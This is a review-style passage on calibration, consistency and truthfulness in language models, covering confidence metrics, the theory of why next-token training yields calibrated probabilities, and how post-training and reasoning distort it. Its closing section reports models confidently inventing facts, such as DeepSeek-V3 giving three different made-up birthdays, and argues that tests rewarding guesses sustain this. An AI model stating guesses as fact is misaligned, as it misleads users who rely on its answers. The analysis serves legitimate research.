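# Calibration, consistency and truthfulness in language models: how training and decoding produce them, and when they justify trust

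## What would justify trusting a language model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about medicine, law, history, code and nearly anything else. Their answers are fluent whether right or wrong, so a reader often cannot tell which is which. Researchers who study this problem look at a few properties. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. Consistency is agreement among its answers to the same question or to related ones. Truthfulness means not asserting falsehoods. Many experiments and some theoretical work now examine how training and use produce or destroy these properties, and how much of them a user can see.

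Users can't tell from a model's high test score whether to believe a particular answer. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) imagine two models that are both right 90% of the time. Users of the first know which answers to check because it gives low confidence to most of its errors, while the second model's errors look exactly like its correct answers.

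### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris" and a little to everything else.

These probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity that training pushes up, which is a sum with one term for each predicted token:

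$$\log p(w_1 \mid w_0) + \log p(w_2 \mid w_0, w_1) + \dots + \log p(w_n \mid w_0, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $w_0$ to $w_n$ are the text's tokens in order, and each term is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token based on the tokens before it. The logarithm heavily penalises putting almost no probability on a token that then appears, which is part of why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities.

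The result is a base model, which mostly just continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been post-trained, answered with Bush's name and his dates in office.

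Post-training is everything that turns the first kind of model into the second. Developers usually start with example answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to write answers that this second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces this learned judge with a program that checks answers, such as sums or code (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). In their basic form, neither reward depends on whether the model's probabilities match its success rate.

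Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. With random drawing, two people who ask the same model the same question may get different answers. Many recent assistants also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some search the web. Both change what the final probabilities depend on.

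### Calibration and discrimination on 100 questions

Suppose four models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. They differ only in the confidence they assign to their answers.

| Model | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| B | 70% on all | 70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
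| C | 95% on all | 70 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| D | 99% on 50 answers, 80% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | 0.195 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Model A is calibrated because it is right on 45 of the 50 answers it gives 90% confidence and on 25 of the 50 it gives 50%. Model B is also calibrated, since it always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a group of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show that 70% was the correct confidence to give it.

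The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. All of Model C's answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. Model D has two non-empty bins, with gaps of 0.09 and 0.30, so its ECE is their average, 0.195.

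Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties, so A's AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. For B and C every pair is a tie, so their AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

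So A and B are equally well calibrated, but only A helps in choosing among answers. Somebody who acts only on A's 90% answers gets 45 right and 5 wrong, but passes over 25 correct answers in the other half. A's AUROC is also realistic. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports AUROC values clustering between 0.70 and 0.85 across published results on factual questions.

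Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or ECE deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model could add the same amount to every confidence and keep its AUROC, even though the confidences had become meaningless. Yona and colleagues advise researchers to move away from ECE because it averages over the differences that a user needs. Model B is an example of this problem, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that a model can drive ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

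Good discrimination seems harder to achieve than good calibration. Anyone with a record of D's past answers can make a small conversion table, reading 99% as 90% and 80% as 50%, and D becomes equivalent to A. No such table can turn B into A, because B's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. But users seldom have a record of D's answers, and without one, D's "99%" is misleading. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is sensitive to both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It ranks A first and C last, with B and D close together, B because of its poor discrimination and D because of its poor calibration.

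### Consistency, accuracy, truthfulness and faithful uncertainty

Consistency has no agreed definition. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. The most common, semantic consistency, requires the same answer to questions with the same meaning. Others come from logic. A model that accepts a statement should reject its negation, and a model that accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z should accept that X implies Z. Researchers test consistency either by rewording the input or by running an identical input many times. At a high temperature, the second method exaggerates inconsistency because the software samples unlikely tokens more often.

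A model can be consistent and still wrong. If it always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, however the question is worded and in whatever language, no consistency test will detect the error.

Good average accuracy can also hide a great deal of inconsistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions and checked that each rewording kept the meaning. Decoding was deterministic, so random sampling could not explain differences between answers. Models often answered the original question correctly and a rewording wrongly, and in many cases the reverse. These opposite changes partly cancel in an average, so a benchmark score can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. A user who asks a question once cannot tell whether a different wording would have produced another answer.

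Factual accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Truthfulness concerns what the model asserts, so a model can avoid falsehoods by abstaining, for example by replying "I don't know". Suppose a fifth model answers 40 of the 100 questions, all correctly, and abstains on the other 60. Its accuracy is 40%, far below Model C's, but it has asserted no falsehoods, while C has asserted 30. A model that abstained on every question would be perfectly truthful but useless. This is why Yona and colleagues want evaluators to report accuracy both over all questions and over those the model attempted. For the fifth model, these are 40% and 100%.

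It is less obvious how to count an error that comes with a warning. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible falsehood stated as fact, but many evaluations count every wrong answer as one. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word for confident errors. If answers given with at least 90% confidence count as confident, Model A hallucinates 5 times and Model C 30 times, although both gave 30 wrong answers. The proposal is reasonable as long as the warnings carry information. A model could bring its count to zero by ending every reply with "I may be mistaken", but this would not help anyone, so Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging.

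They ask for faithful uncertainty, meaning that the uncertainty a model expresses in words should match how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A model that replies "I am sure" should give the same answer when asked again, while one that replies "I think, but I'm not certain" should have a real chance of giving a conflicting answer.

A model can express its uncertainty faithfully and still be wrong. The model that always answers "Sydney" can add "I am certain" and be perfectly faithful, because it would give the same answer every time. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will fix them. A calibrated statement need not be faithful either. Model B might give the same answer on nearly every repeat for half of the questions and split evenly between two answers for the rest. Its "70%" would then be right on average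 but would misdescribe how consistently it answers in both halves.

Yona and colleagues defend faithful uncertainty partly because it is feasible. A model's own distribution of answers can be computed from its parameters, whereas the truth about an obscure television series may not be in them. The argument holds up, but an accurate report of the model's internal uncertainty helps the user only if that uncertainty is greater where the model tends to be wrong.

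### Three places to read a model's confidence

In the example above, each model's confidence was given. There are three places to look for a real model's confidence, and results about one need not hold for another.

The oldest is the next-token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

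where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. This works well for a multiple-choice question, where one token (A, B, C or D) is the entire answer. It works badly for free text, because the same answer has many wordings.

Semantic confidence measures how often a model gives the same answer, however it is worded. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to one question at temperature 1, use a second, strong language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form, and group the answers that match. The semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. Suppose a weak model, asked for the capital of France, writes "Paris" 30% of the time, "It's Paris" 25% and "The capital of France is Paris" 15%, and otherwise names Rome or Berlin. No single wording has a probability above 0.30, but the semantic confidence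 in Paris is 0.70.

A third measure, verbalized confidence, is what the model writes about its own certainty, as a number or in a phrase. The same weak model might add "I'm 99% sure". That answer then has three confidence values, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.99, and each correctly measures a different thing.

A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it assigns to its answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer eight sets of fixed-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the probability the model had put on its chosen option. Across individual questions the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When they averaged over whole tasks first, the correlation was 0.48, so the two kinds of confidence are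 moderately related across tasks but only weakly related on the individual questions a user cares about. Part of the reason is that many models rate nearly every answer 8 or 10, so their ratings vary little. The models came from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, up to Qwen3, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest assistants of late 2026.

Even a single measure of a model's confidence can change with how researchers compute it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models for a best guess and a probability on four question sets, which made 20 combinations. They then held each guess fixed and computed the probability of its tokens twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had originally produced the guess. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The AUROC of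 the token probabilities, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, also rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it was better than token probabilities computed after the bare question but worse than those computed after the original prompt. Changing the prompt reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear reversals, and also in 8 when they used ECE.

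Kim and Kang's result offers one explanation for why earlier comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities reached opposite conclusions. It also means that the claim "language models are well calibrated" is incomplete unless the author specifies which kind of confidence was measured, where, and in what kind of model.

### What justified trust requires

Theories of trust in machines predate today's chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Too much trust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned,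 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

Lee and See describe appropriate trust in terms that closely parallel those for a model's confidence. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It has good resolution, the counterpart of discrimination, when differences in the system's ability produce equally large differences in trust. It has specificity when it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Someone who relies on an assistant for the grammar of a letter but checks what it writes about drug doses has specific trust, and may well be right to do both.

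*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If making the system worse would lower a user's trust, that trust was warranted. Trust based on an attractive interface would stay the same, so it is unwarranted even if the system is excellent. The paper also proposes testing this by measuring people's trust, secretly degrading or improving the model, and measuring again. With language models, fluent prose is the obvious candidate for a feature that, like an attractive interface, could produce trust regardless of how trustworthy the system is.

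Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate right cases from wrong ones. They imagine a classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance, and an explanation that shows which kinds of case it does well on. Its accuracy has not changed, but the user can now rely on it for those cases. In the example of the 100 questions, both models are right 70 times, but only Model A gives its user such a pattern.

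*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that a user's ability to evaluate a system does not make the system more accurate but can improve how the person uses it, and the review calls that improvement justified trust. A working definition consistent with all of this is that justified trust means relying on an answer in proportion to the evidence that this kind of answer is right. Relying on it too much or too little is what Lee and See call misuse or disuse. Reliance that is proportionate only by luck, with no evidence behind it, would fail the test of Jacovi and colleagues.

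To have justified trust in one of Model A's answers, a user would need to see the confidence attached to that answer and have grounds for thinking that answers marked 90% are right about nine times in ten on questions like this one. The second requirement is harder to meet. Users can check answers themselves, but ten checked answers are weak evidence, because a model that is right only 70% of the time will still get nine or more out of ten right about 15% of the time. Checking also takes the effort that asking the model was supposed to save. Users can instead rely on someone else's test, but Jacovi and colleagues point out that they then need to know whether the test was trustworthy, above all whether its questions resembled their own.

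Very little of this evidence reaches chat users, who see text but no probabilities, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. Users can roughly estimate semantic confidence by rephrasing the question in a new conversation, which will expose some unstable answers but no stable wrong ones. They can also see any confidence the model states, but they can't interpret it without a record of how often the model is right at that level of confidence. Developers could publish this record by collecting a confidence score for each answer on most of the benchmarks they already run. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, although OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had.

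## Why does next-word training give a model calibrated probabilities?

Base models have fairly well calibrated probabilities even though pretraining never compares a model's confidence with its success rate. Much of the reason is the logarithm in the training objective.

### Why a logarithmic loss favours the true rate

Developers usually write the objective as a loss to minimise, the cross-entropy. It is the average of −log *q* over the training text, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token's loss is 0 when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0.

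The simplest case is a yes/no event. Suppose that in some kind of context the next word is "yes" a fraction *p* of the time and "no" otherwise, and that the model gives "yes" the probability *q*. Its expected loss is

$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

and the slope of this curve is

$$L'(q) = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the expected loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the true rate is 70%, a prediction of 70% has an expected loss of 0.611 (with natural logarithms). Predicting 50% raises the loss to 0.693, 90% to 0.765, and 99% to 1.389.

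Statisticians call a loss a strictly proper scoring rule if reporting the true rate is the only way to minimise its expected value. The Brier score is another example. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If developers rewarded a model with the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, its expected reward for assigning probability *q* to an event that happens 70% of the time would be 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. Training with that rule would push the model to report certainty about the event.

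### Why an overconfident model could easily lower its loss

This calculation describes an ideal model that has found the true probability of every token in every context. Real models are far from that, and a proper loss doesn't guarantee that an imperfect model is calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half of the cases belong to class 0, with measurements spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1, with measurements spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally common, so the right probability is 0.5 throughout that range. An S-shaped curve can't stay flat there and then jump at the edges, so it climbs steadily and gives a probability well over 0.5 for a measurement of 0.9. The fitted curve is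 miscalibrated even though it has the lowest loss of any curve of its kind.

Logistic regression has no way to correct its own output. Suppose a more flexible model gives 90% to a group of events that happen 70% of the time. Adding a rule that replaces 90% with 70% wherever it occurs would reduce its loss on those events from 0.765 to 0.611. The rule requires no new knowledge about any single event. If the model can easily represent such a rule, it should already have learned it in training.

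Błasiok and colleagues turn this into an exact equivalence. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's probability for case *x*, *y* the outcome (1 or 0), ℓ a strictly proper loss, and κ any rule that replaces one probability with another. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x)=v] = v \ \text{ for every } v \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(y,f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y,\kappa(f(x)))] \ \text{ for every } \kappa$$

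The left side is calibration, which means that among the cases given probability *v*, a fraction *v* turn out to be 1. The right side is local loss optimality, which means that no relabelling of the model's own probabilities would lower its loss. If the model is calibrated, the true rate among cases labelled *v* is *v*, and a proper loss is lowest at the true rate, so no relabelling can lower it. If the model is miscalibrated, replacing each *v* with the actual rate lowers the loss.

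The condition is "local" because a model can meet it without being good in any other way. Model B in the 100-question example, which gave every answer 70%, meets it perfectly. Training therefore pushes towards calibration separately from knowledge, and a small model with little knowledge can be as well calibrated as a large one.

The strength of this push depends on how miscalibrated the model is. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of an MIT lecture, take a set of statements *A*, multiply the model's probability for each by 1 + α, and rescale so that everything still sums to 1. At α = 0 the slope of the loss is

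$$\ell'(0) = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

the model's total probability for the set minus the true one. For the model that says 90% where the truth is 70%, the slope is 0.2. Training works by small steps downhill, so it has a slope to follow as long as this gap exists.

However, the gain shrinks quickly as the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for yes/no predictions, correcting an average gap of *d* saves at least 2*d*² of loss. Correcting a gap of 0.2 saves at least 0.08 (the actual saving above was 0.154), but correcting a gap of 0.02 may save as little as 0.0008. Pretraining therefore puts little pressure on the model to remove the last few points of miscalibration, so one should expect approximate calibration at best.

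Real neural networks plausibly meet the condition, but this has not been proved in general. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a relabelling rule is a simple function, which a deep network could represent with a few more layers. A network trained until such a rule would no longer easily reduce its loss should therefore be close to calibrated. They prove this for an idealised kind of training that minimises loss plus a penalty for complexity, and suggest that ordinary training behaves similarly.

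Their account also explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly overconfident. Developers trained those networks on small sets of images until the networks fitted them almost perfectly, and by then a lower loss on the training images no longer meant a lower loss on new ones. Language models learn from so much text that their losses on training text and new text hardly differ, and Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises.

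### Do base models have calibrated token probabilities?

Multiple-choice questions give the most direct test. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a benchmark with questions from 57 disciplines. They computed ECE over all four options of every question, so to score well a model also had to give suitably low probabilities to the wrong options. They then asked the models to state, as a percentage, how likely each option was to be correct.

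| Model (parameters) | Base, token probabilities | Post-trained in chat format, token probabilities | Base, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.456 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.521 |

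The base models' token probabilities had the lowest error in every row, although the post-trained versions answered more questions correctly. The last column shows that base models are poor at stating their confidence even when their token probabilities are good. The theory doesn't cover stated confidence, because cross-entropy loss acts on the probability of the next token, and a percentage the model writes is just more text.

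Base models aren't well calibrated on every task or under every way of measuring confidence. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' messages by what the user wants, with no worked examples in the prompt. Some base models were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.220 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.396 for Llama-3.1-8B. Post-training improved calibration in three of eight pairs of base and post-trained models and worsened it in five. The evaluation approximated confidence from free text instead of reading it off one answer token, which may explain part of the poor calibration. The task is probably also less like ordinary training text than an exam question is.

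### From tokens to meanings

Most questions people ask have no single answer token, and nothing in pretraining groups different wordings of the same answer together. It is therefore surprising that semantic confidence, which counts those wordings as one answer, is also calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed an explanation in a November 2025 paper that later appeared at ICLR 2026.

They extend the rescaling argument to groups of wordings. Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss on those questions by shifting some probability from every wording of its most common answer to the other answers. On the question about the capital of France, this means multiplying the probability of each wording of "Paris" by 6/7 and that of every other answer by 4/3, which turns a 70/30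 split into 60/40.

A language model can't reweight whole answers, though, because it writes one token at a time. It has to work out what the change implies for each token. If the first token is "Paris", the answer is settled, so that token's probability falls by the full factor of 6/7. If the first token is "Rome", its probability rises by 4/3. If the first token is "The", and the chance of ending up at Paris is still 70% after it, its probability shouldn't change at all, and the adjustment has to wait until the name of the city. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the general rule is

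$$\tilde p(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\,\bigr]$$

Here *p* is the old probability of token *z*ᵢ given the tokens before it, and *p̃* is the new one. τ sets how far to raise or lower the favourite answer's probability (*e*^τ is 9/14 in the Paris example), and *g*ᵢ is the probability that the finished answer will have the favourite meaning if the model writes *z*ᵢ next.

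Everything in the rule is easy to compute except *g*ᵢ, the model's forecast of its own answer. At the first token, the model needs to predict how its answers would be distributed across meanings, but it doesn't need to identify the correct meaning. This is easy for the capital of France, but for a long calculation the model usually can't predict its result until it has done the work.

Only part of this argument is proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that semantic calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality with respect to these reweightings, for any way of grouping answers. They also prove that a model with access to the forecasts could carry out the reweighting with a small additional circuit. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but training might not find it. They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Earlier theory supports this assumption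 in simplified settings, but nobody has proved it for language models trained in the usual way.

### The experiments

The theory predicts that base models will be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step before it answers, or after post-training on rewards or preferences, which doesn't minimise a proper loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions were primary-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure factual questions (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples, answered in a single word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. They sampled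 50 answers per question at temperature 1 to measure semantic confidence, then used a smoothed version of ECE to compare it with how often the most common answer was right.

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, even though they had learned far fewer facts. This similarity is to be expected if calibration comes from the form of the loss.

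Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.03 or less in both direct styles, while the post-trained version's error reached 0.95 in its worst style. An error that large is possible only if a model gives the same answer nearly every time and is nearly always wrong. Some of it may come from formatting, since Nakkiran and colleagues had to filter out replies in which models, Qwen models in particular, reasoned at length when told to reply in one word.

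A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B separates the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first version had only been pretrained. The second had also learned to imitate example answers, which uses the same cross-entropy loss. The third had gone through both stages and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers people preferred over the ones they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, because only DPO does not use the proper loss. The result is also more specific than the abstract of the conference version, which attributes miscalibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. But one family of models is weak evidence for a general claim about preference training, and the comparison does not explain why rewards distort confidence.

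Step-by-step reasoning made even base models miscalibrated in mathematics. Unexpectedly, they became underconfident. Suppose 20 of a model's 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 30 scatter over many wrong ones. The most common answer is correct, but its semantic confidence is only 40%. This pattern was typical on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right without having a large majority. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems. The base models were calibrated on the same questions when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause their underconfidence.

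The most direct test of the mechanism used adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a fixed model. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers to GSM8K questions from five Qwen2.5 base models in all three styles. For each combination of model and style, they trained an adapter to give the final answer immediately, without the surrounding sentence or reasoning, and to match the model's own distribution of answers, right or wrong. The model was well calibrated where the adapter matched this distribution closely on unseen questions, and poorly calibrated where it did not.

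This evidence supports the theory, but it consists of only 15 points from one model family and one dataset. Most of the failures involved step-by-step reasoning, so some other difference between reasoning and direct answering could produce the same pattern. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, is more informative because it was the one exception among the direct answers. When it replied in full sentences, its adapter did badly and its calibration was poor. The test needs no answer key, so developers could in principle use it to predict where a base model will be calibrated.

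### Limits and objections

Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so a model can be calibrated on TriviaQA overall while being overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration should also hold within any subset whose questions the model can easily recognise, which would explain why one model can be calibrated on both trivia and arithmetic. Their argument is less reassuring for someone whose question belongs to a group that the model can't tell apart from the rest.

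Calibration also requires questions that resemble the training text. Cross-entropy trains the model to match what people wrote, so it learns to give a false statement a high probability where people often write it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, but they did not test this. Even a perfectly calibrated model should be wrong on 40% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence.

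Calibration can also worsen as a model generates longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' uncertainty about their own text with their loss on human text, which should match if the models are well calibrated. Uncertainty per token rose as the models wrote more, up to the study's limit of 1,024 tokens, while loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from human text, but when generating, it builds on its own earlier tokens, including occasional odd ones that disrupt its later predictions. Larger models reduced the error only slightly for prose. At a scaling exponent of −0.10, within the measured range, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

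I think this finding is compatible with the idea that pretraining leaves no easy gains unused. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could remove the excess uncertainty without increasing its loss by adjusting each token's probability according to the expected uncertainty of the text that would follow. They consider this impractical because it depends on accurate forecasts of future text. In both studies, calibration fails where correcting it would require the model to predict its own output far ahead.

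Developers deal with the drift by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. Both change the distribution of answers, so a result measured at temperature 1 may not hold for an assistant that runs with other settings.

Another objection is that the usual way of measuring a model's confidence overstates it. Researchers choose the most common answer and compute its share of the same samples, but Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that an answer is often the most common partly by luck. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one makes up 62% of 10 samples on average and 56% of 50, although its true probability is 50%. They propose choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another.

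The held-out method is also biased. When the first batch picks an answer that isn't the model's most likely one, the second batch gives too low a confidence. For some moderately close questions, the method reports a smaller calibration error than the usual method does, but one further from the true value. With 50 samples, the usual method's bias is modest, and it disappears when one answer clearly dominates. This bias can't explain an error of 0.95, but it is larger than the differences between well calibrated base models, so rankings among those models mean little.

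*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) also complicates the claim that post-training and reasoning break semantic calibration. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models, and used only post-trained and reasoning models to test long answers to science and mathematics questions. In that test, agreement among ten sampled answers tracked correctness well, while token-based and stated confidence did not. They conclude that semantic calibration survives multi-step reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of what Nakkiran and colleagues found in mathematics.

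Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, so the samples could not spread over dozens of wrong answers as they can on an open problem. They also mainly report the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if a model's confidence is always 20 points too high. Their result is good evidence that agreement between samples remains informative after post-training, but weaker evidence that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right.

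Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, likewise found that agreement tracks correctness across nine reasoning models. They also tested taking the confidence from the matching base model, which might help if post-training damages calibration. This confidence was poorly calibrated on their mathematics and factual questions. The theory gives a reason to expect this, since a base model's calibration depends on its ability to predict its own answers, and it has no comparable basis for predicting what another model will conclude after pages of reasoning.

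## Why do models state falsehoods instead of admitting that they do not know?

Language models often present a guess as fact when they are unsure, though they could decline to answer or add a warning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

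*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining makes a base model produce plausible falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Later training removes some of these falsehoods, but many survive because developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing. Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

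### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

A model could avoid stating falsehoods by always abstaining or by repeating only true sentences from its training text. But pretraining pushes a model to match the whole distribution of text, including sentences that were not in its training text, which is hard to do without making errors.

Kalai and colleagues measure this difficulty by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The training text follows a distribution *p* that contains no errors, and the model has learned a distribution *p̂*. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates falls in *E*.

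The judging task presents one statement at a time. Half the time it is a valid statement drawn from *p*, and half the time it is an error picked at random from *E*. Any language model can do this task without further training. It labels a statement valid if *p̂* gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of statements that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), then

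$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The second term is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements it rates above the threshold and their total share of real text. Pretraining keeps δ small, by the rescaling argument above.

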